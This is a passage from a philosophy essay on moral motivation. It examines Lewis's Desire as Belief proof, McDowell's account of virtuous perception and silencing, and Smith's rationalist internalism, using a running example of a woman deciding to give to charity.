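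Edwards welcomes the second kind of answer. He proposes to define besires by their role in accounting for both the objectivity and the motivating force of moral judgments, and argues that this definition allows for besires that motivate only contingently. But if a besire can exist without motivating anyone, it is no longer clear why we should prefer it to the kind of belief Dancy described.

Another problem is that belief and desire can differ in strength. Ana could become less and less eager to give while remaining just as confident that giving is right. This does not refute besires, because a single state can have two magnitudes, as a sound has both pitch and loudness. But if belief and desire are one state, we might expect Ana's desire to give to be as strong as her confidence that giving is right. Lewis made this expectation precise and proved that a rational person could not satisfy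 it for long.

### The thesis that desire matches belief

Decision theory represents a person's beliefs and desires with numbers. Her credence in a claim is how confident she is of it, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). C(A) stands for her credence in A, and C(B given A) for her credence in B supposing that A is true.

V(A) measures how much Ana values A's being true. If A could come true in several ways, V(A) is the average of their values, weighted by how probable each way is given A. Suppose Ana has arranged to send a tenth of her income to a charity but does not know whether the bank has carried out the transfer. Let A be the claim that the money arrives. She thinks that if the money arrives, it is equally likely to do good, which she values at 1, and to be wasted, which she values at 0. V(A) is then 1/2.

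Lewis wrote Å, pronounced "A-halo", for the claim that it would be good for A to be true. His thesis, which he called Desire as Belief, is that for any claim A and any rational person:

V(A) = C(Å)

On this thesis, if Ana is 70 per cent confident that the money's arrival would be good, she desires it to degree 0.7. Goodness does not come in degrees here, so the number measures only her confidence. As Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief*, Lewis meant the thesis to cover both beliefs that are necessarily accompanied by a matching desire and besires, which are single states that play the roles of both belief and desire.

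### Why the match cannot last

The proof also needs a rule for learning. When a rational person learns E and nothing else, her new credence in any claim should equal her old credence in that claim given E. Lewis's original 1988 proof was algebraic, and he later called it "needlessly complicated". His simpler 1996 argument goes as follows.

1. By the thesis, V(A) = C(Å) before Ana learns anything.
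2. Suppose she learns A. Her credence in Å becomes C(Å given A), so by the thesis her new value for A must also be C(Å given A).
3. Learning A does not change how much she values A, because V(A) was already an average over the ways A could be true.
4. Therefore C(Å given A) = C(Å).

A and Å must be independent, meaning that learning the money has arrived would not change Ana's confidence that its arrival is good. Since the thesis is about all rational states of mind, A and Å must also remain independent whatever else she learns.

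They do not. Suppose Ana has a credence of 1/2 in each of A and Å, and the two are independent. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 1/4. A friend who knows all about both the bank and the charity tells her only that at least one of the two claims is true. This rules out the combination in which both are false, and each of the other three now has a probability of 1/3.

| Possibility | Before | After learning "A or Å" |
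|---|---|---|
| The money arrives, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The money arrives, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The money does not arrive, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The money does not arrive, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

Ana's credence in Å has risen to 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Her credence in Å given A is the first row's share of the first two rows' combined probability, which is still 1/2. The friend's news did not rule out any of the ways the money could arrive or change their relative likelihood, so she still values its arrival at 1/2, and her desire is now lower than her belief in Å.

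Whatever the starting credences, learning "A or Å" raises the credence in Å and leaves the credence in Å given A unchanged, provided that all four combinations were possible to begin with. Other news can lower the credence in Å. If the friend had ruled out only the third possibility, that the money does not arrive but would have been good, Ana's credence in Å would have fallen to 1/3. Her credence in Å given A would have stayed at 1/2, so her desire would have exceeded her belief. Hájek and Pettit observe that because the gaps can be large and go in either direction, it doesn't help to say that desire only roughly matches belief or is proportional to it.

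The proof does not apply to people who are certain. If Ana's credence in Å is 1, her credence in Å given A is also 1, and no news of this kind can make them differ. The proof therefore does not refute an anti-Humean who claims only that anyone fully convinced that an act is right has some desire to do it. It also does not affect Dancy or Shafer-Landau, who say that moral beliefs can motivate but do not claim that confidence and desire always match.

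### Who else needs the match

Philosophers other than anti-Humeans also have reason to want some version of the thesis. J. Robert G. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, notes that expressivists who identify thinking something good with desiring it would also expect the two to match, but for the opposite reason, since they think the supposed belief is really a desire. Externalists may want a match too. As Graham Oddie pointed out, they can treat as an ideal a person who desires things exactly as much as she believes them to be good. If Lewis is right, that person cannot stay rational while keeping her desires matched to her beliefs about what is good.

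Stefánsson and Bradley add that the thesis is not really anti-Humean. A Humean such as Smith can accept it because it describes what rationality requires, not what necessarily happens in people's minds. They also note that the proof would work just as well if Å meant that A would satisfy Ana's considered desires, rather than that A is objectively good. Since the result causes this much trouble for all the main positions, it gives us little reason to choose the Humean one.

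### Changing what desire has to match

The simplest way to avoid the contradiction is to match desire with a different belief. Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed that V(A) = C(Å given A). On this proposal, how much Ana wants the money to arrive equals how confident she is that its arrival would be good, supposing that it arrives. In the example, both sides of the equation are 1/2 before and after the friend speaks.

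According to Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Lewis argued that Price's thesis amounts to saying that every rational person values things according to how probable they make one particular claim, roughly that something objectively good happens. Two rational people with the same credences would then have to desire the same things. Lewis did not claim that the thesis was inconsistent, and he accepted that it was a form of anti-Humeanism. But he thought it was the wrong form, presumably because it leaves so little room for rational people to differ.

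This objection is weak for anyone who thinks moral judgments are beliefs about an objective matter. If Ana and her brother are both rational and agree about every fact, including which outcomes are good, it isn't absurd to expect them to want the same outcomes. Campbell argues that Price could in any case let the relevant claim vary from person to person.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, matched the strength of a desire with expected goodness. Suppose Ana thinks that if the money arrives, there is a 60 per cent chance that things will be good to degree 10 and a 40 per cent chance that they will be good to degree 5. Her desire for the money to arrive should then have strength 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. Decision theory already calculates value this way, with "value" in place of "goodness", so Lewis's proof unsurprisingly does not refute Broome's proposal. Broome thought that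 Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it. They would still disagree about whether an outcome's goodness ultimately depends on what people desire.

Degrees of goodness also fix a separate fault in Lewis's thesis. Stefánsson and Bradley imagine that two of your friends fall off a boat. You are almost certain that saving either one would be good, so on Lewis's thesis you must desire each rescue almost as strongly as you can desire anything. You therefore cannot desire saving both about twice as much. If you are 90 per cent sure that saving one would be good and 95 per cent sure that saving both would be, the second rescue adds only about 5 per cent to the strength of your desire. Nobody who cared about both friends would feel that way, so the thesis would be a poor account of desire even without the contradiction Lewis found in it.

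Broome's account has a drawback for anti-Humeans, however. As Robert Williams notes, it gives a motivating role to beliefs about how good complete outcomes are. We might have hoped instead to explain the effect of a simpler belief, such as Ana's belief that giving this money to charity is good.

### Questioning the decision theory

*David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (Byrne and Hájek 1997) gives the anti-Humean three other replies to the proof. The proof might apply only to extremely idealised agents, or decision theory might be unable to express what anti-Humeans mean. Or we might use a different measure of desire from causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about rather than by what it is evidence for.

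If Ana's brother calls an ambulance, that is bad news because it suggests that he is ill. But if he is ill, the call will help. Lewis's measure of value includes the bad news, whereas a causal measure includes only the help. On the causal measure, learning that he has called an ambulance can change how much Ana values the call, because she now thinks it more likely that he needed one. Lewis's proof assumes that learning that a proposition is true never changes its value, so the proof fails on the causal measure.

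Robert Williams shows that the contradiction often returns. If someone already knows exactly how outcomes depend on acts, an act gives her no further evidence about that, so the two measures agree and the proof applies to her as before. One version of causal decision theory avoids the result, but Williams rejects it for other reasons. He would rather question whether every claim can be learned on its own. It is hard to say how Ana could learn that either the money has arrived or its arrival would be good, without learning anything more about either.

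Stefánsson and Bradley object to the assumption about learning even without the causal measure. In the standard version of the decision theory that Lewis used, a claim's value reflects how welcome it would be to learn that the claim is true. If you are almost certain to survive the day, hearing that you will is hardly exciting. Once you are certain of something, its value becomes neutral. The objection depends on how we measure desire. They accept that Ana's ranking of outcomes may stay the same throughout, but Lewis also needed the number that measures her desire to stay the same.

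### Letting the content of "good" change

Lewis's proof assumes that Å is the same claim before and after the friend speaks. Hájek and Pettit consider what happens if the claim changes. Suppose that "the money's arrival is good" means "I approve of the money's arrival". When Ana's attitudes change, the sentence no longer states quite the same thing, so we can't show that her credence in it must come to differ from the strength of her desire. Lewis had seen this possibility and thought that "no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory", since with enough freedom we can always find a claim whose probability equals the strength of a desire.

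This view also makes moral disagreement harder to explain. If "good" means "what I approve of", Ana and her brother do not contradict each other when she calls giving good and he denies it. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume they have similar minds can treat such a difference as a sign that one of them has gone wrong, so they have a reason to argue even without a contradiction.

Their proposal works better for "right". Many philosophers think that the right act is the one with the best expected results according to the agent's own evidence. What is right for Ana then depends on her credences, even if what is good does not. The friend's news may change which act is right for her, not just her opinion of a fixed fact. This version suits her case because her judgment that she ought to give is a judgment about what is right. She and her brother can still disagree about what is good.

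Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the content of "good" fixed and instead separate facts from values. They treat each possible world as a pair of all the ordinary facts and all the truths about what is good. If a person's credences about the two are independent, learning ordinary facts never changes her credences about values, and Lewis's thesis can hold both before and after she learns them. The friend's news that either the money has arrived or its arrival would be good is not an ordinary fact, because it mixes fact and value. Bradley and List argue that when someone learns a mixed claim A, we should expect her valuation of A to change, so Lewis's assumption that it stays the same is no longer plausible.

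This explains well why the example seems contrived. It fits less well with how Ana reached her conclusion, because reading ordinary facts about poverty made her more confident that giving was right. Bradley and List can explain this, since how good giving is depends on circumstances she did not know about. But they accept that the thesis is most defensible for complete descriptions of the facts, and "Ana gives a tenth of her income" is far from complete. Like Broome, they connect desire most securely with beliefs about whole situations. Some anti-Humeans, such as John McDowell, attribute the power to motivate to a virtuous person's whole conception of a situation from the outset.

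## The third option through virtue: seeing what a situation requires

McDowell's version of anti-Humeanism starts from what a kind person notices. Suppose Ana is about to leave for a party when her friend Tom, who has just lost his job, calls round. He says he is fine, a little too cheerfully, and Ana stays in to talk to him. McDowell argued in *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978) and *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that what a kind person sees in a situation like this can fully explain what she does. On his view, Ana sees Tom's distress as a reason to stay, and seeing it that way is a kind of knowledge that moves her without a separate desire.

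This claim covers fewer people than the anti-Humean views described so far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some virtue theorists hold that only one type of moral belief necessarily motivates, the type that belongs to a complete view of a situation and of how to live. On this account, only a virtuous person sees the situation that way, so McDowell can accept that many people sincerely believe they ought to comfort a friend but go to the party anyway.

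### From noticing to acting

The argument in *Virtue and Reason* runs roughly as follows.

1. A kind person reliably acts kindly when the situation requires it. She does not do so from blind habit, so on each occasion she must be aware that the situation requires it.
2. Reliable awareness of this sort is knowledge, and the ability to have it resembles perception.
3. What she is aware of must be her whole reason for acting. If she also needed an incentive, such as a good reputation, her act would not be kind.
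4. Her sensitivity to what situations require therefore fully explains her kind acts.
5. A virtue is whatever state explains the acts that display it, so kindness is this sensitivity.

Ana does not need the concept of kindness for this. She may think only that staying is the thing to do. Kindness is also more than a tendency to spare people's feelings. If Tom asked her for a dishonest reference that would keep a better applicant from getting the job, she would have to see that the other applicant's rights mattered more. McDowell concluded that kindness, fairness and all the other virtues belong to a single sensitivity.

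The move from the third step to the fourth is the weak one. Wanting Tom not to suffer would not be an ulterior motive, unlike wanting a good reputation. A Humean can agree that Tom's distress is Ana's whole reason for staying, and add that it moves her because she does not want him to be miserable. McDowell noticed a related gap, since two people might have the same reason and only one of them act on it. In most of the rest of his argument, he tries to show that anyone who fails to act does not see quite what the virtuous person sees.

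### Desires that we ascribe afterwards

McDowell's 1978 paper answered Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*. Bakhurst (2022) explains the disagreement in *Categorical Moral Requirements*. The rules of chess apply to players whatever they want, but they bind only people who are playing. Foot thought that moral reasons similarly depend on people's deeper concerns and commitments. McDowell replied that a person's view of a situation can give her a reason to act that does not depend on her desires. We can truly say afterwards that Ana wanted to comfort Tom, but she wanted to because she saw that he needed comfort.

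Nagel had said much the same about a prudent person's desire to prepare for the future. McDowell also rejected the idea that virtuous people start with a "neutral conception of the facts" that everyone else shares, and that a desire then makes the action attractive (quoted in Sinhababu 2016, *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*).

Mark Platts used the ambiguity of the word "desire" to pose a dilemma for Humeans. If desires must be felt, then people often act without them, but if we ascribe a desire to everyone who acts on purpose, that desire explains nothing. Proctor (2010), in *How moral knowledge motivates*, names the dilemma after Platts and rejects the Humean theory. Humeans can avoid the dilemma by treating desire as a disposition, which can help cause a person's action even if she does not feel it.

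In *Moral Vision* (1988), David McNaughton developed the proposal in terms of direction of fit. He argued that being aware of a moral requirement means seeing a situation as demanding a response. This awareness has both directions of fit, which makes it a besire. *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency* (2005) interprets moral judgments, as McDowell conceives them, as besires too.

But awareness of a requirement does not always move people. A guest can know that a club requires ties and still have no inclination to wear one. McNaughton's view depends on moral requirements being different, and an externalist will ask why they should be. Skelton (1997), in *Three Accounts of Cognitivist Internalism Undermined*, concludes that neither McNaughton nor Dancy refutes the Humean premise.

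### Why rules cannot replace the seeing

A Humean might split Ana's thinking into a principle, that one should comfort friends in trouble, and a fact, that Tom is in trouble. Anyone could notice the fact and ignore it, so her motivation would come from her commitment to the principle, which the Humean would call a desire.

McDowell objected that no principle or list of principles captures what a kind person knows. Some friends in trouble want company, some want to be left alone, and some say they want to be left alone but don't mean it. However carefully someone writes a code, applying it mechanically will sometimes seem wrong even to its author. Philosophers call this feature of morality uncodifiability. We use rough generalisations and examples to teach children to be kind, and rely on the children to see what kindness requires in new cases.

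On McDowell's view, Ana can get something right without following a rule. He supported this with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, and then continues 1,004, 1,008. Nothing the pupil did before that point had ruled this out. We expect people to write 1,002 because we share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again, and repeating the rule would not give that sense to someone who lacked it. Arithmetic depends on this shared sense and is still knowledge, so McDowell thought the same could be true of kindness.

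McDowell then used uncodifiability to argue against the Humean division. Ana's host is expecting her, so she could act on more than one concern. Her concern for her friends, together with Tom's trouble, would explain why she stayed even if she thought she ought to have gone to the party. To explain why she stayed because it was the thing to do, we have to add that Tom's trouble stood out to her as the fact that mattered. McDowell called this the perception of salience.

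If this perception is a belief plus a desire, the Humean should be able to say which desire. Concern for friends is not enough, for the reason just given, but Ana's whole conception of how to live would be. McDowell agreed that such a conception motivates. But no rules sum it up, so we can describe it only by describing how she sees particular situations. We therefore can't separate it from her perception and leave a neutral belief behind.

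Sinhababu replies that desires can be just as hard to codify. He says he could not write rules ranking everyone by how attractive he finds them, because many desires are involved and they conflict. Stable desires also produce consistent behaviour without rules, as when people procrastinate in predictable ways.

McDowell seems to me to rely too heavily on this point, because even when we can't describe two things separately, one can exist without the other. We may be able to describe a wine critic's taste only by pointing to the wines she has enjoyed. Yet she could lose all pleasure in wine and still know which bottles she would once have loved.

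### Silencing

McDowell had a second reason for denying that people who fail to act see what a virtuous person sees. It comes from Aristotle's distinction between virtue and self-control. Suppose Ana's brother, who is self-controlled, is there too. He stays with Tom only after a struggle, in which he weighs the party against Tom's distress and decides that the distress matters more. Ana, if she is fully virtuous, does no weighing. The party would normally be a reason to go out, but Tom's distress "silences" it, in McDowell's term, so that tonight she does not count it as a reason at all.

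McDowell thought that the distinction between virtue and self-control would otherwise make no sense. If a brave person gave danger some weight as a reason to run away, we might as well picture her feeling an equally strong inclination to run, and she would then be no different from someone who masters her fear. The difference must lie in how the two people see the situation, so neither the self-controlled person nor the weak-willed person who gives in fully shares the virtuous person's view. Each has something close to that view, clouded by a contrary desire.

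Critics find this standard unrealistically high, since a person who is tempted by adultery and resists may seem no less virtuous than someone who sees nothing in its favour. Bakhurst replies that a virtuous person can vividly understand the attractions of an act while seeing no reason to do it. He adds that only sufficiently serious moral reasons silence others. An accused person's innocence silences any reason of convenience for convicting her, but a good non-moral reason for a trivial lie can outweigh the moral reason against it. Vigani (2019), in *Virtuous Construal*, also defends silencing by limiting its scope.

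Other virtue ethicists reject silencing and say that virtuous people differ from self-controlled ones only in having no inner conflict. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* argues that this criticism of McDowell is at most half right. If it were entirely right, a Humean could explain the distinction by saying that a virtuous person's desires do not conflict.

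Sinhababu accepts that silencing happens and explains it without appealing to any special perception. In his example, he can't go to a party because he has to supervise an exam. He knows he is too responsible to leave his students without an exam, so he thinks of the party wistfully but never weighs it, just as he wouldn't weigh a party on another continent. On his account, we stop weighing an option once we know that we won't take it. Moral considerations can be silenced in the same way. Before he gave up meat, he recognised that animals suffered for it, but did not weigh their suffering against the taste of sausage.

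McDowell could answer that the cases differ, because the meat-eater still thinks the suffering is a reason but has stopped attending to it, whereas Ana thinks the party is no reason to leave. But if Ana can appreciate what she is missing, as Bakhurst allows, her state of mind is hard to distinguish from the wistfulness Sinhababu describes. Silencing therefore gives little support to either side.

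It also limits what McDowell's proposal can explain. When Ana concluded that she ought to give a tenth of her income, she still wanted a new kitchen and counted it as a reason to keep the money. By McDowell's standard she did not have a fully virtuous person's view of her situation, yet her conclusion gave her some motivation. An account of perfect virtue does not explain where that motivation came from.

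### Two people who agree on the facts

Now suppose that Ana stays but her brother goes to the party. Before he leaves, they agree that Tom has lost his job and is more upset than he admits, that company would comfort him, and that the party will be fun. They agree on every fact that either of them can put into words.

A Humean will say that Ana and her brother see the same situation but want different things. McDowell will say that they see the situation differently, because Tom's distress stands out to Ana as the fact that settles what to do, while to her brother it is one fact among several. This is a difference in thought, and it can exist even if they would list the same facts, just as two people can know where every piece is on a chessboard when only one of them sees the threat to the king.

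Sinhababu thinks desire explains this difference too. He compares a hungry person who sees strawberries with a kind person who sees a pedestrian with a broken leg. The strawberries hold the hungry person's attention, and she quickly thinks of ways to get them. The injured man likewise holds the kind person's attention, and she quickly thinks of ways to help him. She grows impatient if her phone is slow to start, as the hungry person does in a slow queue. Vividness strengthens both reactions, so hearing the man moan affects her more than watching him through a window. Someone who has just eaten may ignore the strawberries, and a callous person may ignore the man or think of robbing him. McDowell needs desire to explain hunger and a special form of perception to explain kindness, whereas Sinhababu explains both with desire.

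The comparison explains well what Ana notices. It is less clear that it explains her thought that Tom's distress calls for her to stay, since a hungry person does not usually think that strawberries require anyone to eat them. Sinhababu agrees that morality is objective and deliciousness is not. He traces this difference to moral concepts and holds that moral judgments are beliefs, so he can say that Ana has both a moral belief and a desire that directs her attention.

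In *Seeing and Caring* (1995), Margaret Little gave caring a larger part in moral knowledge. She argued that people who care about others notice morally important details more reliably, and that nobody can fully understand moral concepts for themselves without certain emotions and motives. A Humean can accept the first claim, because it means only that desire improves attention. The second threatens the Humean view more. If Ana's brother had never cared about anyone, he might be able to apply the word "cruel" only by copying other people. But this would show only that caring is needed to acquire the concept, and someone who has acquired it might later stop caring.

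McDowell conceded that a person can appreciate what it is like to be inside a way of thinking that she does not share, if it is close enough to her own. Suppose Ana's brother is a novelist who can predict what she will find salient, even in situations new to them both. He understands her way of seeing, but on McDowell's view he does not share it. It is then hard to say what sharing it would add, apart from being moved.

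### When a kind person becomes depressed

The same question arises when one person's motivation changes. Ana has been kind for years, then becomes so depressed that she cannot bring herself to answer the door when Tom visits. Externalists use such listlessness to argue that someone can hold a moral belief without being motivated to act on it. McDowell has to say whether Ana has lost her perception of what Tom needs or only her motivation.

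McDowell's explanation of weak will does not fit Ana. The weak-willed person's view is clouded by a desire to do something else, but depressed Ana doesn't want to do anything else in place of going to the party. His notes contain two other suggestions. The first is that virtue consists of the sensitivity together with freedom from states that obstruct it. Ana could then see exactly what she used to see, while depression stopped it from moving her. This is plausible, but it means that the perception does not guarantee motivation. It also brings McDowell close to Dancy's view that beliefs can motivate by themselves but don't always.

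McDowell preferred the second suggestion, that an obstruction prevents a person from achieving the virtuous view in the first place. This is a version of the usual anti-Humean explanation of depression, and it has the same weakness. It fits Ana if she says that nothing seems to call for a response from her, but it fits poorly if she hears the strain in Tom's voice, knows that he needs company, and calls her brother with precise advice about what to say and what to avoid.

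Evidence other than whether she acts could help decide between these descriptions. We could check what she notices without prompting, whether she can still tell which of two friends needs her more, and how well she judges cases unlike any she has met. But a decline in all of these would not settle the matter, because McDowell would expect it if her perception had failed, and Sinhababu would expect it because desire directs attention.

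A better test would be to point out the strain in Tom's voice and then ask her what he needs. If she judges new cases as well as she did before her illness and accepts that she ought to go to him, but still feels no inclination to go, a Humean has the simpler explanation. A defender of McDowell could insist that she comprehends her old way of seeing but no longer shares it. But unless the defender can name some other difference in what she understands, the claim that virtuous perception always motivates has become true by definition.

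McDowell's view would gain support if careful tests repeatedly showed that people who lose their motivation also misjudge new cases, even when someone points out the relevant facts. The support would be stronger if helping them understand those cases restored their motivation. McDowell observed that a skilful description sometimes makes a person see a situation differently after arguments have run out. Even then, a Humean could say that the description had made Tom's suffering more vivid and so strengthened an existing desire. That explanation could be ruled out only if the description motivated someone who had no earlier concern for Tom or anyone like him.

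## Keeping all three: what a fully rational self would want

If depressed Ana still sees what Tom needs and still believes that she ought to give a tenth of her income, the fault may lie in her rationality rather than her moral beliefs. Hume and Bernard Williams argued that pure reason cannot be the basis of morality because it cannot motivate anyone. In *Skepticism about practical reason*, Korsgaard (1986) replied that a requirement of reason has to be able to motivate people only in so far as they are rational. A tired student may accept every premise of a valid argument but not its conclusion, and the argument is still valid. Similarly, reason may require Ana to give even if she feels no pull towards giving.

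Korsgaard inferred that doubts about whether reason can motivate us always depend on doubts about what it requires us to do. If reason only requires Ana to pursue what she already wants effectively, it cannot require her to give unless giving serves one of her aims. But if reason does require her to give, a fully rational Ana would be moved to give, and we need no separate explanation of how reason could move her. This removes the separate doubt about motivation, but it does not establish that reason requires anything moral. It also concerns what people have reason to do, whereas internalism concerns what they judge, and Ana might have a reason she has never noticed.

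Smith's 1994 solution is that moral judgments are beliefs about what our fully rational selves would want us to do, and that these beliefs motivate us insofar as we are rational. This is rationalist internalism, a form of conditional internalism that limits the link between judgment and motivation to rational people.

### From "it is right" to "I want to"

Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, sets out the argument in detail. In outline, it runs:

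1. If it is right for someone to do something, she has a reason to do it.
2. What she has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational.
3. So if she judges that it is right to do something, she believes that her fully rational self would want her to do it.
4. If she believes this and has no desire to do it, her state of mind is incoherent, and she is to that extent irrational.
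5. So if she is rational, she wants to do it.

A reason here is a consideration that justifies an act, not the belief and desire that explain why someone did it. Smith supports the first step with an example that Skelton retells. After a long discussion, a man agrees that he ought to give to famine relief. At the next opportunity, he says he is convinced that he ought to give, but not that he has any reason to. We would be puzzled, because the discussion seemed to be about whether he had a reason to give. So when Ana concluded that she ought to give, she presumably concluded that she had a reason to do so. A moral cynic would reject this step because he thinks morality requires things he has no reason to do.

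The second step depends on what "fully rational" means. In Strandberg's summary, a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes imagining each option vividly and making one's desires coherent and unified. Suppose Ana wants to help a sick child whose photograph she has seen but is indifferent to a sick child in the next village. If she finds no difference between the children that matters to her, her concern would make more sense as part of a general desire to help sick children. Reasoning could then give her a new desire that is not a means to satisfying an old one. Smith counts the resulting reasons as moral if they have the right sort of content, such as helping people flourish or treating them with equal respect.

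The fully rational self is an adviser rather than a model to copy. In Smith's example, you have just lost a humiliating game of squash. A fully rational version of you would calmly shake your opponent's hand, but if you tried it, you would hit him in the face with your racket. Your rational self would therefore want you to leave the court. Similarly, a fully rational Ana could keep her donation in her current account until December, but the actual Ana would have spent it on the kitchen by then, so her rational self would want her to set up a monthly transfer.

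For the fourth step, Smith compares two people who both believe that they would want to do something if their desires were fully informed, coherent and unified. Only one of them wants to do it. The other lacks a desire that he himself thinks a better set of desires would contain, so his state of mind is less coherent, even if his belief is false. Like him, depressed Ana believes that her rational self would want her to give, but she has no desire to.

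All three of the original claims now seem to hold. Ana's judgment is a belief. It motivates her if she is rational. Her motivation still involves a desire, which is distinct from the belief, since she can lose one and keep the other. But Smith gives up the strongest Humean thesis, that a belief cannot produce a desire without an earlier desire. As Suikkanen explains the view, rational people have a disposition towards coherence, and this disposition produces the missing desire.

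A strict Humean may say that the disposition is itself a desire to be rational. Smith considers a similar question in 2024 with the example of a man who pinches himself whenever he does not most want to do what he believes he has most reason to do. The pain brings his desires into line with that belief. He might pinch himself because he wants to be rational, or his belief might trigger the pinch as a reflex. Smith thinks either would count as self-control, but he has good reason to prefer something like the reflex when addressing the puzzle about motivation. If Ana came to want to give only because she wanted to be coherent, she would be at least as open to the charge of fetishism as the externalist's good person, who wants to do whatever is right.

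### How a belief can clash with a missing desire

Geoffrey Sayre-McCord questioned in 1997 whether a belief and a desire can be incoherent with each other at all, and Suikkanen develops the objection. Two beliefs are consistent if they could both be true, and two desires are consistent if both could be satisfied. By extension, a belief and a desire are consistent if the belief could be true while the desire is satisfied. Ana believes that her fully rational self would want her to give. That belief could be true whether she gives or keeps the money, so by this test it is consistent with both a desire to give and a desire to keep the money.

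According to Suikkanen, Smith answered that if desires can cohere with one another, this also explains how a belief can cohere with a desire. That seems doubtful, since Ana's belief is not a desire. Suikkanen agrees that her indifference seems incoherent, but objects that Smith has replaced a mysterious necessary connection with a mysterious coherence relation. A philosopher who thinks that rightness is a special property outside the natural world could equally say, without further explanation, that believing an act to be right coheres better with wanting to do it.

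The test is too narrow, though. Suppose Ana intends to give, believes that she can do so only by filling in a form, and has no intention of filling it in. Her belief could be true and her intention could succeed, yet something is plainly wrong with her state of mind. So beliefs and motives can be incoherent in ways the test doesn't detect. This doesn't settle the matter in Smith's favour, because Ana's existing aim of giving explains what is wrong in the form case, but when she is depressed, she may have no aim that her indifference frustrates.

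In 2024, Smith mentions a better explanation, taken from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A belief is correct if it is true. Thomson's idea, applied to desire, is that a desire for something is correct if that thing is desirable. Whatever shows that giving is desirable would then support wanting to give, much as evidence supports a belief. If Ana thought giving was desirable but did not want to give, she would be like someone who thinks the evidence proves a claim but does not believe it.

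This answer is promising, but it makes desires much more like beliefs than Hume allowed. It also doesn't answer Suikkanen's complaint that Smith has no advantage over other cognitivists. Anyone who thinks desires can be correct can say that believing an act is desirable calls for a desire to do it, whatever desirability turns out to be.

Strandberg finds a further problem in the word "rational", which covers two demands:

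- Want what you would want if your desires were completely coherent.
- Want what you believe you would want if your desires were completely coherent.

Wanting what you believe your fully rational self would want can conflict with wanting what it would actually want if your belief is mistaken. Suppose Ana's fully rational self would want her to spend the money on her sick relative, but Ana thinks it would want her to give the money to charity. If she comes to want to give to charity, she does what she should by the standard of her own beliefs, but she may move further from the desires she would have if she were fully rational.

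Conflicts of this kind also arise outside Smith's theory. A juror who trusts a convincing but lying witness responds rationally to the evidence and ends up further from the truth. But because Ana's judgment may be false, only the demand that people want what they believe their rational selves would want can support internalism. By itself that demand is almost empty, since anyone who meets it trivially wants what they think their rational self would want. Smith therefore needs an independent account of why Ana's belief and her indifference don't fit together, and Thomson's idea is the best candidate he offers.

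### What the adviser knows

Jackson (2024), in *The Moral Problem: A Correction to the Key Thought*, objects to the requirement that the fully rational self have all the relevant information. Jane is treating John for a serious but not life-threatening disease, and must choose one of three drugs. She is almost certain that one of drugs A and C would cure him completely and that the other would kill him, but she has no way to find out which. Drug B would very probably cure him partially. Drug A is in fact the complete cure.

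A conscientious doctor would give B. If that is what Jane ought to do, Smith's account of rightness is wrong about this case, because a fully informed Jane would want her to give A. If instead, as some philosophers insist, Jane ought to give A even though she cannot know it, Smith's account of motivation has a problem. Jane gives B because she thinks it right, yet she knows that a fully informed adviser would want her to give A or C, not B.

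Ana's position is similar if she has to choose between a reliable charity and two others, one of which does enormous good while the other does serious harm. Smith can reply with his distinction between what a person objectively has reason to do and what she has reason to do given her expectations. She works out the latter by multiplying the desirability of each outcome by how likely she thinks it is. The reliable charity may then come out best. But if this is the judgment that moves Ana, the third step of the argument needs revision, because she does not believe that her fully informed self would want her to choose that charity. Jackson recommends dropping the requirement of full information and thinks Smith's central idea would survive.

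An adviser must also consider the faults of the person she advises, and Strandberg argues that this threatens the objectivity of moral judgments. He changes the squash example so that you are able to shake hands without hitting your opponent, but probably won't manage it. Your fully rational self would still want you to leave. Even so, Strandberg thinks it would be desirable for you to shake hands. Suppose that Ana's brother has the same income as Ana but resents giving so strongly that he would probably take it out on his family if he gave a tenth. His adviser might want him to give very little, while Ana's wants her to give a tenth. What is right for each of them would then depend partly on what they happen to want, which Smith was trying to avoid.

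One can answer that a person's desires are part of his circumstances. Strandberg finds this strained, but it is more natural than he allows. A doctor can apply the same standard of health to two patients and prescribe them different doses, and anyone with the brother's temper would get the same advice. It is still troubling that a man can reduce his moral obligations by being resentful. Tubert's *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* defends the adviser model but accepts that it depends on the actual psychology of the person advised. Tubert argues that, because of this dependence, the model can account only for reasons that have an essential connection with motivation.

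### Why all rational people have to agree

So far, Ana's judgment has concerned only what her own fully rational self would want. Her brother may start from such different desires that no amount of information and reflection would lead him to want what she wants. "Giving is right" would then mean something different when he said it than when she did. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, compares this to etiquette. The same remark may be polite by one group's code and rude by another's, so people from the two groups who argue about whether it was rude may just be talking past each other.

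Smith wanted moral judgments to be about something objective that Ana and her brother can disagree about. He therefore held that fully rational people would all want the same thing done in any given circumstances. When Ana judges that it is right to give, she believes that everyone's fully rational self would want a person in her position to give.

The agreement also has to be necessary. Smith asks us to imagine that everyone alive wants only one thing for its own sake, which is for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. They agree only by luck, and if they had all wanted something else, different acts would have been right. To rule this out, he required convergence among all possible beings whose desires are immune to rational criticism, including beings with a very different psychology from ours.

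If no such convergence exists, every judgment that an act is right is false. This would not undermine Smith's explanation of motivation, because the coherence argument depends on what Ana believes about her fully rational self, whether or not that belief is true. So Smith could say that an error theorist can accept all three of the original claims. People who doubt the convergence but still make moral judgments are a greater difficulty. Suppose Ana's brother thinks that cruelty is wrong but that some possible rational beings would approve of it. On Smith's analysis, the brother's beliefs contradict each other, though he may never notice, because the analysis is not supposed to be obvious to everyone who makes moral judgments.

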